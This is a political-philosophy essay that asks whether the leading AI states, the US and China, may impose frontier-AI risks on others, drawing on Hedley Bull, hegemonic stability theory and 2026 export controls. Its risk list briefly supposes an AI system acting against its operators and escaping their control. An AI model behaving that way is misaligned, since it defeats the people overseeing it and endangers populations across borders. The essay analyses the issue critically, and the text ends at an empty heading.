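# Great-power responsibility as a justification for AI risk-taking

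## What great-power responsibility means and how it might justify AI risks

Great-power responsibility is the idea that the strongest states owe the rest of the world more than other states do, because peace depends more on how they behave. It is usually paired with the idea that states with these extra duties may also hold rights that others lack. In international relations, both ideas are associated mainly with the English School, a tradition that studies the society states form with one another and whose leading figure was Hedley Bull (1932–1985). The ideas now bear on artificial intelligence because companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and some of the harm those systems could do would fall on people in countries that have no part in building them. If the two states bear special responsibilities for international order, perhaps they should also be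 permitted to take risks that affect everyone else.

### Equal in law, unequal in power

An international society is a group of states that accept common rules and share institutions, though no government stands above them. Bull used "institution" to mean a "set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals" (quoted by Williams in *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*), rather than an organisation with a headquarters and staff. He counted five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the special responsibilities of the great powers. War is included because states have sometimes fought to enforce the law or to keep the balance. Great-power management is the usual name for the practice behind the great powers' special responsibilities, in which the strongest states maintain order through their relations with one another and their influence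 over other states.

The word "management" is older than the theory. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, used it to describe the procedures that the victors over Napoleon set up at the Congress of Vienna. Alexander Astrov, writing for E-International Relations, quotes Castlereagh's reasoning that the great powers should treat the other states respectfully as a body, keep power in their own hands "by concert and management", and avoid openly claiming authority. This would give them "a sort of sanction" for what they had already decided to do.

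Castlereagh had reason to be delicate, because all sovereign states are equal in law, but in practice only a few can start or prevent a general war. The founders of the United Nations had to accommodate both facts when they met at San Francisco in 1945. According to *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (Bisley, 2012), most delegates had concluded from the failure of the League of Nations that, without a central authority, only states with large resources can make others comply with rules. The planners therefore offered the great powers permanent seats on a Security Council and a veto over its decisions, and in return the great powers took on responsibility for international peace. A group of states led by the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, tried to limit the veto and failed.

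There are two reasons for that bargain. The first is that states that do more for order deserve a larger say in it, and the second is that they would not have joined without one. Bisley stresses that American participation was in doubt, and that without the veto the United States Senate would have rejected the Charter, as it had rejected the League. A small state might sensibly accept the veto to get the Americans into the organisation, without agreeing that they deserved it.

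### Strength and recognised role

Many scholars define a great power by its strength. The German historian Leopold von Ranke suggested that a great power must be able to hold its own against all the others, even if they unite. John Mearsheimer, an American realist (realists explain world politics chiefly by power and self-interest), sets a lower bar. According to Morris's *How Great is Britain?*, he requires a state to have enough military force to put up a fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state in the world. Kenneth Waltz, another realist, adds population, territory, resources, economic capacity, political stability and competence. Other writers define a great power by how far its interests extend. Martin Wight, a founder of the English School, held that great powers had interests as wide as the system of states itself.

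Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, thought that strength was necessary but not sufficient to make a state a great power. As Morris sets out his definition, a great power belongs to a group of states of comparable power and stands in the front rank militarily. Others must also recognise it as having "certain special rights and duties", and its own leaders and people must believe that it has them. Bull concluded from this last condition that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were not, properly speaking, great powers, since neither they nor anyone else regarded them as holding such rights and duties.

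Many readers will see that verdict as a reason to drop the clause, as Berridge and Young (1988) do in *What is ‘a Great Power’?*. They deny that a great power requires formal recognition, interests of general scope or any inclination to behave responsibly. Their view surely works as an account of who can win wars, but strength alone does not entitle a state to anything. Waltz allowed that the most capable states take on special responsibilities, but in his account they do so when the work is "worthwhile and possible", much as a large landowner might mend a public road that he uses. A state that acts for its own convenience may help its neighbours, but it does not thereby gain rights over them.

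Anyone who wants to derive privileges from great-power standing therefore needs the recognised role, which depends on what other states think. According to *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society*, states held changing and sometimes competing views about which of them counted as great powers, even during the golden age of great-power management. The role also does not require selflessness. Bull remarked that great powers maintain the order they prefer, and Morris adds that they sit at the top of it.

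English School writers call a power legitimate when other states accept that it is entitled to its role. Legitimacy in this sense depends on those states' opinions, so they may accept a power without good reason or reject one they have good reason to accept.

### Who leads in frontier AI, and which risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of late 2026, the leading states are the United States and China. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls them the world's two leading AI powers in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), and points to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as evidence that China is no longer merely catching up. Xue Lan, the institute's dean, is more guarded in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English, saying that large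 models need specialised talent and a lot of computing power, and that "perhaps only China and the United States" have the resources to work at that level.

Xue and Xiao are colleagues at one Chinese institute, so they are not neutral judges of China's standing. They also make different claims, Xue about resources and Xiao about results. But Xiao reports that recent Chinese models have raised fears in Washington of losing the American lead, so Chinese writers are hardly alone in pairing the two countries. The argument about responsibility requires only that China and the United States be well ahead of other states, not that they be level with each other.

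Four kinds of risk from frontier AI could cross borders:

- Loss of control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it, they fail to stop it, and the effects spread through networks that many countries share.
- Cyberattack: attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software on which hospitals, banks and power grids abroad also depend.
- Biological misuse: someone uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen, and the resulting outbreak spreads far from where it began.
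- Military accident: armed forces rely on an AI system that misreads a situation, and a clash begins or grows before commanders can correct the error.

Xue considers loss of control the most worrying of the risks he discusses, and believes that both it and malicious use have already begun to emerge. Exposing others to a chance of such harm imposes a risk on them, even if the harm never occurs.

### The argument in five steps

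A defender of the leading AI states could reason as follows.

1. International order needs managers, because no government stands above states.
2. The states that manage order carry burdens that other states do not.
3. Those burdens earn the managers privileges that other states do not have.
4. Leading in frontier AI is part of managing international order.
5. So the leading AI states may expose everyone else to the risks of frontier AI.

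This argument is a reconstruction from several sources. The first three steps follow the logic of San Francisco and of Bull. Franklin Roosevelt stated a version of the second step when he insisted that power "must be linked with responsibility" (quoted by Morris). The application to AI is recent, and the people who make it tend to stop well short of the argument's conclusion. Xiao infers from the joint lead of China and the United States that they "share a responsibility to cooperate", and Xue infers that China's responsibility as a major country is to connect its own development with the world's. Neither infers that a great power may endanger anyone. Still, a government that presses on with frontier AI while describing itself as the responsible power relies on something like the whole argument, which is easier to examine when every step is stated.

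Bull's position supports premises 1 to 3, subject to conditions on how the great powers behave. Bisley disputes premise 1 on historical grounds. He argues that the political and social conditions that let great powers supply order disappeared over a hundred years ago, so the UN's founders relied on an arrangement that was already out of date. If he is right, order may still need managing, but the great powers are the wrong ones to manage it.

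Supporters of a single dominant state that leads on AI safety rely mainly on premise 4. They hold that staying ahead is itself a way of keeping order, because the leader can set standards and restrain less careful rivals. They give the managing role to one state, whereas Bull had a group in mind. *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* (2009) helps them extend his idea by arguing that hegemony, the primacy of one state, could be an institution of international society, by analogy with the great powers. But the analogy rests on social recognition as well as material power, so material power alone is not enough.

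Recognition is also the basis of another objection to premise 3. Some hold that special responsibilities must be conferred by other states, so a state gains no privilege by taking on burdens that nobody asked it to carry. Friedmann (2014) describes a way of talking about "responsible power", common among both diplomats and scholars, in which a state's responsibilities grow with its power and it secures legitimate great-power status by meeting them. He finds it paradoxical to equate greatness with responsibility if responsibility means accountability. A great power would then have to answer for its conduct to the same states over which it has authority.

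Other critics accept the burdens in premise 2 but reject the privileges in premise 3 altogether. They assign duties by causation, capacity and benefit. The United States and China owe more than other states because their firms create the risk, and because the two countries are best placed to reduce it and profit from the technology. On this view, the extra burdens are obligations they already have, so meeting them earns no privileges.

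Postcolonial critics question the order that premise 1 takes for granted. Williams relays the historian Edward Keene's objection that Bull's account of international society leaves out colonialism. Alongside the society of sovereign equals, European states managed other orders, made up of colonies and peoples with some intermediate status, under different rules. On this view, asking who should manage order without asking whose order it is and who bears its burdens repeats the omission.

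Premise 4 is perhaps the least secure. There is some precedent for extending the managerial role. *Great power management in international society* traces the institution from the eighteenth century onward, including its shift from traditional to non-traditional security, which commonly covers matters such as pandemics and climate change. Yet Bull, as Morris notes, confined the special responsibilities to order between states. That would include a military accident with AI, but not a system that escapes its developer's control, at least until governments quarrel over the consequences. Morris also finds little scholarly support for the idea that economic strength alone could make a state a great power, and an AI lead without military power would presumably not be enough either. The United States and China already have the military power. It is unclear whether their work on AI is part of their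 role as managers or simply something two large economies do for profit and advantage, since a state can build the most capable systems without managing their dangers.

A reader who accepts all four premises may still reject the conclusion, because a state that carries special burdens may earn some privileges but not this one. A permanent seat and a veto give a state more say in common decisions. The privilege in step 5 is to put other people in danger, and the ethics of imposing risks may forbid that even to a good manager.

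### Permitted, excusable, or binding on others

The word "may" in step 5 could mean three different things. The strongest states might be *permitted* to take the risk, and so do no wrong by taking it. Taking the risk might instead be wrong but *excusable*, because the circumstances reduce the blame. Or other states might be bound to *accept* the risk-taking, so that they would act wrongly if they obstructed it, imposed sanctions over it or demanded compensation.

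Permission to take a risk does not by itself oblige others to accept it. A boxer is permitted to hit his opponent, but the opponent is also permitted to duck. Similarly, the United States could be within its rights to develop a dangerous system while Brazil or Kenya was within its rights to organise against it. To show that other states must not resist, a defender of the argument needs more than the claim that great powers are useful in managing international order. The defender might appeal, for example, to the consent of those exposed to the risk or to a fair procedure in which they took part.

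An excuse works differently again. A cashier who hands over the takings at gunpoint has a good excuse, and a government that approves a risky AI project because it believes a rival is about to do the same may have a similar but weaker one. Even with this excuse, the government keeps any duty it has to warn those at risk and repair the damage. The excuse also doesn't depend on being a great power, since a small country with a frontier laboratory and a frightening neighbour could plead it just as well. A leading state that rests its case on pressure from its rival is therefore no longer relying on premises 1 to 4.

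Governments have an interest in blurring the three. Castlereagh advised getting outward signs of acceptance from states that "cannot well withhold" them. His advice did not address whether the great powers were permitted to do what they had decided on.

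## Hedley Bull's case for great-power management and the conditions he set

The ninth chapter of Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* contains the best-known argument that the strongest states may hold a special position because of what they do for order. Bull asked what the great powers are, what part they play in international order, and what part they were playing when he wrote. He defended great-power management without much admiring the great powers, and he attached conditions to it. Three years later he judged that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was living up to the role.

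### A say in common decisions

Bull defined a great power as a state with front-rank military strength, comparable with that of its peers, and a recognised role with special rights and duties. Hast reports in a study of spheres of influence that Bull held that great powers claim the right to help decide issues affecting the peace and security of the whole system, and that other states grant them this right. The matching duty is to modify their own policies in light of their managerial responsibilities. A government that keeps its existing plans and relabels them as a contribution to world order has not taken on this duty.

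Bisley describes the privilege more broadly. In his summary of the managerial idea, great powers may exempt themselves from key norms and laws, and in return they must help to manage order and protect its values. Managerial privileges are the rights and exemptions that a great power claims because it helps to keep order. If a leading AI state claims an exemption from the rules, that might conceivably cover the risks of frontier AI. A right to take part in common decisions would not cover them, because a state that imposes a risk on others by itself has bypassed the common decision.

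Bull also expected the role to carry burdens. In 1964 he asked whether Britain and France should take it on, with its "risks and sacrifices" as well as its rewards, or settle for comfort like Holland and Sweden. Loke uses the passage as an epigraph in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*. Bull meant risks that Britain and France would run themselves. A defender of the leading AI states must instead argue that a great power earns its rewards partly by making other people run risks.

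### Six services to order

Bull defined international order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of international society. He ranked the survival of the society of states above peace and above the independence of any one state. A war that stopped one country from conquering all the others could therefore serve order, however much it harmed the people living where it was fought.

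The great powers serve order partly through their dealings with one another, in three ways:

- They preserve the general balance of power, so that no single state can dictate to the rest.
- They try to avoid crises among themselves, or to control the ones that break out, as Washington and Moscow did over Cuban missiles in 1962.
- They try to limit the wars that they fail to prevent. In the Korean War, American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years, but their governments kept the ground war on the peninsula.

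The other three services concern the great powers' relations with other states. Great powers can use their local preponderance (their superior strength in their own region), agree to respect one another's spheres of influence, or act jointly, an arrangement diplomats call a concert.

Bull distinguished three forms of preponderance by how much force they involve, and Hast gives his examples. Under *dominance*, a great power habitually uses force against weaker neighbours and disregards their sovereignty, as the United States did in Central America and the Caribbean from the late nineteenth century until 1933. Under *primacy*, it leads without force or threats, as the United States did in NATO. Under *hegemony*, which lies between the two, it uses force only occasionally and reluctantly. The Soviet Union, for example, acknowledged the sovereignty of the Eastern European states, but under the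 Brezhnev Doctrine of 1968 it treated a threat to socialism in any of them as a threat to the whole socialist community. Bull concluded that the hegemony of the two superpowers produced a kind of order, even though people regarded it as unjust.

The distinction applies fairly easily to AI. A leading AI state that wanted to stop smaller countries from training dangerous systems could persuade them, threaten them occasionally, or coerce them routinely. All three policies might reduce the danger, but those countries would clearly find persuasion easiest to accept. Other states may therefore lack reason to accept a great power's conduct even when it produces order.

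Spheres of influence keep order by showing rivals where not to interfere. Bull distinguished recognising that a power dominates an area from agreeing that it has a right to do so. The United States did not send troops when Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 or occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it never conceded that Moscow was entitled to do either. Other states might likewise tolerate a leading power's AI programme because they see no safe way to stop it, in which case their restraint would be better evidence of that power's strength than of their consent.

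Bull did not claim that great powers reliably perform these services. Loke emphasises that his list states roles they "can, and sometimes do, play", rather than describing their behaviour. In 1968 Bull had written that they take up responsibility for managing international politics only intermittently. His older colleague Martin Wight was harsher. Bisley quotes Wight's remark that great powers like to call themselves more restrained than small ones, but in fact "wish to monopolize the right to create international conflict". Bull certainly knew this view. Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, considers Bull's chapters on the five institutions highly derivative of Wight's *Power Politics*, which Bull later helped to edit. On this point, though, Bull departed from Wight, or was at least more hopeful.

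### Why inequality makes order easier

Bull argued that great powers make some of their contribution to order without any effort. In a passage that Loke quotes, he attributed this contribution to "the sheer facts of inequality of power", then added that great powers may also choose policies that promote order.

Bull argues, roughly, that inequality between states simplifies international politics. If all states were equally strong, any of them could refuse to give way on any question, and it is hard to see how a dispute between them would ever end. Because states are in fact very unequal, the strong can ignore the demands of the weak, and other states know whose agreement a settlement needs.

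The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If all the members were equally powerful, a quarrel between any two could be as dangerous as any other. Five great powers form only ten pairs. The comparison is crude, since small states can start large wars, but it shows why someone who cares mainly about order might prefer a world with a few strong states to one with many equal ones.

The simplification harms the weak, because their demands are left out of consideration. The strong also deserve no credit for it, just as nobody owes anything to a mountain range that keeps the peace between two hostile countries for centuries. If special burdens are to justify special privileges, the burdens must be things that great powers do, often at some sacrifice, rather than the mere fact of their size.

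The same simplification may be useful in AI for as long as only the United States and China can build the most capable systems. During that time, a limit on the most dangerous work needs the agreement of two governments rather than possibly dozens. This concentration makes an agreement easier to reach if both states want one, but it does not make them want one, and they may race each other instead.

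### Does management differ from the balance of power?

Critics have wondered whether great-power management is a separate institution. Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, points out that war, diplomacy, international law and the balance of power were familiar before Bull wrote about them, but it is not obvious what "management" refers to in practice. It seems to mean keeping the balance of power when great powers deal with one another, and the strong getting their way when they deal with weaker states, as realists had long argued.

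Astrov traces the trouble to Bull's wish to avoid the "domestic analogy", which means reasoning about the society of states as if it were a state. Bull held that great powers are great by right and not only by strength. But he could not say that they have a right to rule, because that would make them a kind of government. So he described their right in terms of other practices, such as balancing, and the right lost its distinct content.

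Astrov reports a reply from Ian Clark, another English School writer. Clark accepts that great powers both shape international society and owe their status to it, and he argues that international society would disappear without the directorate of great powers. If he is right, management is more than a by-product of the balance of power, because the whole society depends on it. But on Clark's account, as Astrov presents it, the directorate depends on consent among the great powers themselves. This puts them in something close to the position of a sovereign over the other states, which brings back the domestic analogy, a serious drawback of his reply.

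Astrov also discusses an argument that starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In seventeenth-century Europe, "police" meant the methods a state used to increase its forces while keeping itself in good order. Since a badly run state could upset the European balance, its neighbours had an interest in how it governed itself. On this view, management means shaping how other states govern themselves while treating them as free to do so, which differs from both balancing and plain coercion. If the United States or China drew up standards for testing frontier AI and other governments adopted them, that would be management in this sense. But Astrov observes that experts and administrators do such work, that powerful states often hand it to private agencies, and that there is not much "great" about it. Military power and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council add little to the technical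 knowledge needed to write good safety standards.

The objection seems to me overstated about relations among the great powers but strong about their treatment of weaker states. Management among the great powers is more than balancing, because a balance of power can come about without anyone intending it, whereas controlling a crisis takes deliberate restraint. A state can also restore the balance by fighting a war that a responsible manager would have tried to prevent. In dealings with weaker states, however, a great power that exploits its preponderance to keep order may look from the outside just like one that exploits it for gain. Bull's best answer is that weaker states accept the first arrangement as legitimate, and will go on accepting it only if the great powers behave in certain ways. If the great powers do not meet those conditions, his position differs little from the realists'.

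### Four conditions for acceptance

Bull set out four conditions that great powers must meet if other states are to go on accepting their special position.

**Bull held that great powers should not make their special position too explicit.** International society rests on the formal equality of states, and Bull thought a great power that spelled out all its special rights would provoke more antagonism than the international order could bear. Castlereagh gave much the same advice at Vienna. Such discretion may well win acceptance, but it is a peculiar moral condition, because weaker states might be acquiescing in something they would reject if they saw it clearly. The problem is worse when the privilege involves danger, since people put at risk by an AI project have a strong interest in knowing who made the decision.

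**Great powers should avoid conspicuously disorderly acts.** A state that invades its neighbours or tears up agreements weakens its own claim to be keeping order. Bull was thinking of acts that other governments can see and resent, but imposing a risk can be nearly invisible until the harm occurs. A government that lets a laboratory run a dangerous AI system crosses no border and uses no force. As long as no harm occurs, it may satisfy this condition for years while behaving recklessly.

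**They should satisfy some of the demands for just change.** In the 1970s many of these demands came from Asian, African and Latin American states, which wanted an end to colonial and white-minority rule and a fairer distribution of the world's wealth. Bull's "some" is cautious, and he was describing what would keep the great powers acceptable, not everything justice required. He later leaned further towards justice, and Loke quotes him arguing in 1983 that "order in international relations is best preserved by meeting demands for justice", and that justice in turn needs a setting of order.

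**Great powers should give secondary powers a place.** Secondary powers are states below the first rank but strong enough to matter, especially in their own regions. They can obstruct the great powers' arrangements and have little reason to support ones that exclude them.

How much the third condition demands depends on what one thinks international society is for. English School writers divide on this into pluralists, who want rules that let different states coexist, and solidarists, who want international society to pursue justice and often put individuals before states. A pluralist might be satisfied if the leading AI powers kept their military systems from starting a war, while a solidarist would also ask what they had done for people in poor countries who could die in an AI-assisted epidemic. Loke treats the two positions as ends of a spectrum, and Bull is hard to place at either end.

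All four conditions concern legitimacy in the sense of acceptance by other states, which is weaker than justification. Bisley concedes that weaker states' consent is sometimes begrudging, and thinks they give it because the arrangement serves their basic interests. An arrangement can serve those interests without being justified. Still, a great power that avoids disorder, yields to some just demands and shares decisions, as the conditions require, treats other states better, whatever its motive, and gives them better reasons to accept it.

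Bull did not say how many states must accept a great power's role, or how anyone would know when they had stopped accepting it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use his conditions as a test. Hall makes the broader complaint that Bull glossed over how international society makes, enforces and legitimises its rules.

### "The Great Irresponsibles?"

Bull was still willing to use them, or something close to them, against the superpowers. In 1980 he published "The Great Irresponsibles?", an article on the United States, the Soviet Union and world order, in the Canadian journal *International Journal*. The title echoes a hope that Alfred Zimmern, an early scholar of international relations, expressed in 1939. Zimmern thought that moral responsibility might one day transform power so thoroughly that there would no longer be Great Powers, only "Great Responsibles" (quoted by Loke).

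Bull thought that neither superpower was behaving as a great power should. Each had the military strength and claimed the standing, but he complained, broadly, that they had become absorbed in their own concerns and rivalry and no longer shaped their policies with enough regard for the rest of international society. They were therefore failing in the basic duty in his definition, which requires a great power to modify its policies because of its position.

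Events at the time made the charge easy to believe. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, a conspicuously disorderly act. A few days later, because of the invasion, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The two failures were hardly equal, but the superpowers were managing their relations less well just as the danger was growing. Negotiations over poorer countries' demands for a new economic order had also produced little.

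The verdict also exposes a tension in Bull's theory. He had made recognition part of the definition of a great power, and had even denied the title to Nazi Germany, yet in 1980 he still counted the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers. The most natural reading is that a state may keep the recognised role for some time while performing it badly, but its claim to the privileges weakens. The difficulty is that no other states were available to take over the role.

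Bull's readiness to change his mind was consistent with his method. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, shows that Bull repeatedly judged the institutions only by the role they played "at present", and argues that later readers can legitimately revise those judgements. Nothing in *The Anarchical Society* therefore gives any state a permanent licence. If Bull was right that the superpowers served order in some respects in the 1970s, it doesn't follow that the United States and China do so today, in AI or anything else.

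### What the conditions would require in AI

The table applies Bull's conditions to AI, which he never did himself. The duties and signs in it were derived for this report, and neither Bull nor his commentators proposed them. The first two rows list duties of restraint, and the last two list duties of stewardship, meaning care for interests beyond the leading state's own.

| Bull's condition | Duty of a leading AI state | Observable sign that it meets the duty |
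|---|---|---|
| Do not make the special position too explicit | Claim no standing exemption for its own laboratories from rules that it wants others to follow | It applies to its own frontier AI the testing and incident-reporting rules that it urges on other states, and publishes its reasons for any exception |
| Avoid conspicuously disorderly acts | Refrain from using AI to attack other societies, and stop work at home that recklessly endangers them | It halts or delays a particular system when tests show a serious danger to people abroad, and promptly warns the affected states after an incident |
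| Meet some demands for just change | Give ground to states that share the risks but have little share in the control or the gains | It carries out a costly concession that those states asked for, such as paying for their access to safety testing or funding a compensation scheme |
| Give secondary powers a place | Include other capable states in decisions about shared risks | Those states see test results before the leading state decides, and the record shows that their objections changed some decisions |

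Two of these duties go beyond what Bull wrote. He advised great powers not to advertise their special position, and a state could follow that advice by keeping its exemptions quiet. The duty in the first row is stricter because the state must not claim a standing exemption and must publicly explain any exception it makes. The second row covers reckless development as well as open aggression, because otherwise a state could endanger the whole world and still be orderly in Bull's terms.

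The signs of responsibility are mostly a state's actions, not the results it hopes for. A year without an AI disaster would be a poor sign, since a careless state might have been lucky. Changed decisions and concessions that set back a state's own interests are better evidence, because a state acting only for its own convenience would have less reason to make them. This evidence is not conclusive, since a rich country can buy a good reputation fairly cheaply and somebody still has to decide what counts as reckless. Friedmann observes that a state asserting its greatness wants other states to recognise its own standards, whereas responsibility involves answering to standards already in place. A leading AI state that wrote the tests, chose the testers and announced that it had passed would be asserting greatness in this way.

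If a state did all that the table requires and other states could verify it, however, then on Bull's reasoning it would have a good claim to a large say in how the world governs frontier AI. That would not entitle it to expose everyone else to the risks as it saw fit, because it would have earned its say partly by stopping reckless work.

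## The case that a dominant state should lead on AI safety

Bull expected the great powers to keep order as a group. Since the 1970s, many American political scientists have argued that one dominant state does this better, and that without one it may not get done at all. They were writing about trade and money, but the same reasoning best supports premise 4 of the five-step argument, that leading in frontier AI is part of managing international order.

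### One stabiliser

The theory starts with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who blamed the economic disorder between the world wars on the lack of a leader. Britain could no longer lead, and the United States did not want to. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, set out his reasoning. International economic stability is a public good, which means that no country can be kept from enjoying it and one country's use leaves no less for the others. A small country's contribution barely affects whether the good exists, and the country benefits anyway if others provide it. Small and medium-sized countries therefore tend to free-ride, or benefit without contributing, and a world with only such countries supplies too little of the good. A dominant state can supply it alone and benefits enough to want to, so Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer,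 one stabilizer".

The dominant state has to keep its market open during recessions, supply the currency that other countries trade in, provide ready money in a crisis and send investment to poorer regions. Scholars called the idea hegemonic stability theory, using "hegemony" to mean any predominance of one state, a broader sense than Bull's. Kindleberger disliked the term and preferred to speak of leadership, and of a country that takes charge and accepts responsibility.

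Reich and Lebow (2017), who are hostile to the theory, describe in *Influence and Hegemony* how its later supporters turned an explanation into a justification. These supporters hold that the United States acts out of self-interest but is entitled to do so because other countries gain stability and prosperity. In their view, its leadership includes setting the agenda and building the rules and institutions. Their argument is close to premise 3, which derives privileges from burdens.

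### A programme that costs 30

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety programme costs $30 billion and yields $100 billion in benefits worldwide. The world gains $70 billion, so the programme is worth funding. A state that receives $40 billion of the benefits will pay for the programme alone, because it still gains $10 billion, and other countries get the remaining $60 billion in benefits for free. A state that receives only $20 billion would lose $10 billion by paying alone, so it does not pay, even though the programme is worth just as much to the world.

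The same figures give a rough idea of what a leader could fairly ask for in return. The state that captures 40 would have gone ahead even if it got nothing from the others, like Waltz's landowner mending the road. The state that captures 20 has a better case. If it asks the other countries for 15 of the 80 they stand to receive, it ends up 5 ahead and they end up 65 ahead. A leader's claim to something in return is therefore weakest when it would gain from leading anyway. American AI companies expect large profits from frontier AI, and the American government expects strategic advantages, so the United States is closer to the first case than the second.

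A leader that can compel payment might also demand more than is fair. It could take 75 of that 80 and still leave the other countries slightly better off than with no programme. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the leader provides the good and others enjoy it, from a "coercive" one, in which the leader makes them contribute. People who defend hegemony for its benefits often have the benevolent strand in mind, but a state with enough power to lead can usually coerce others too.

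Snidal's main objection is that the theory assumes states without a leader cannot organise themselves to supply the good, which he thought likely to be false. In the example, two states that capture 20 each could pay 15 each and both come out 5 ahead. Neither could safely drop out, because the other would then face the full cost of 30 and give up. If a third state of the same size joined, each would pay only 10, but the arrangement would be less secure, because any two could supply the good without the third and each state would prefer to be the one that stays out. A group of medium-sized states can therefore replace the leader if they settle who belongs to the group and hold one another to it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* sets a similar condition for a "group hegemon", a few great powers that stabilise the system jointly. They need an institution to shape their behaviour,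 since otherwise distrust and the temptation to defect return.

The historical record supports Snidal, though not decisively. Krasner was among the scholars who predicted in the 1970s that American decline would close and destabilise the world economy. He and Webb later found that the American share of the industrial countries' output had dropped from about 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, yet trade had continued to grow faster than output and the system had not collapsed. This counts against the theory, but the American decline had levelled off in the early 1970s, so nobody had seen the world economy run without a very strong United States. Almost thirty years later, Reich and Lebow found the leader's functions spread among several powers. They also argue that the United States had at times undermined the order it claimed to uphold.

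### Which safety goods can a leader withhold?

The theory also assumes that the good is public. Critics pointed out that free trade is a doubtful example, because a state can shut particular countries out of its market. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thinks they overstate their case. The same doubt arises about AI safety. If a supplier can exclude other countries from a good, they cannot free-ride on it. The supplier can also charge them for it, so there is less need for a dominant state to provide it at a loss.

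A laboratory can keep safety research secret until someone publishes it, after which it is hard to withhold. Other countries can benefit from the research even while it is secret. If a finding stops an American system from escaping its developer's control, people in Kenya are safer whether or not anyone there has read the paper.

With *model testing* too, a government can keep its methods and results to itself, but everyone benefits when a test prevents a dangerous release. In a speech on 10 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Other countries would see those practices only if one of the two chose to share them.

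*Incident warnings* are easy to restrict and take almost no effort to pass on. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A third country would gain if a warning helped Washington or Beijing contain an accident, but it might not hear about the accident in time to protect itself. The channel is also a safety good that two rivals supply together, which fits Snidal's argument better than Kindleberger's.

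*Access to defensive systems* is the easiest to withhold. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic lets only selected organisations use it. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports around 50 of them, and NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) about 200. These organisations use the model to find and patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. When they fix a widely used program, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including people in countries without access. But a foreign hospital that runs its own software doesn't benefit unless someone with access examines that software.

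### Two attempts at exclusion

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that the company had just released to the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

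Britain asked for an exemption, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports Washington's answer as "zero chance". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, as a good member of Snidal's group would, yet Britain lost access along with everyone else. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

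A government can thus cut foreigners off from a defensive tool within hours, crudely at first and then more selectively, but it may find it harder to block the underlying ability. Anthropic said that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the flaws shown in the demonstration that seemed to have prompted the order. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order withheld two products while much of the capability remained available to foreigners.

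European reactions show how middle powers might respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman who said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Some researchers called for European models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, proposes a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines and South Korea with its memory chips. But she wants the coalition to bargain for access to frontier systems, and it would not necessarily fund safety efforts.

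The chip restrictions of November 2026 had a narrower target. Advanced chips are not public goods, because a chip in use by one customer is unavailable to another. The United States already restricted their sale to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the limit with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for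 such customers. Exports to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries now need a licence too.

The rule was needed because the earlier restrictions left large gaps. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing power could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. It is too early to know how much of that the rule will stop. The United States can exclude others from both chips and models, but only imperfectly and with some harm to countries it is not targeting.

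Supporters of American leadership can reasonably reply that keeping dangerous systems away from attackers protects everybody, including the people whom the controls exclude. On that view, the public good is the reduced danger, and the leader supplies it through exclusion. But the reply depends on the United States excluding the right people, and in June it excluded British defenders along with everyone else.

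### The lead as the public good

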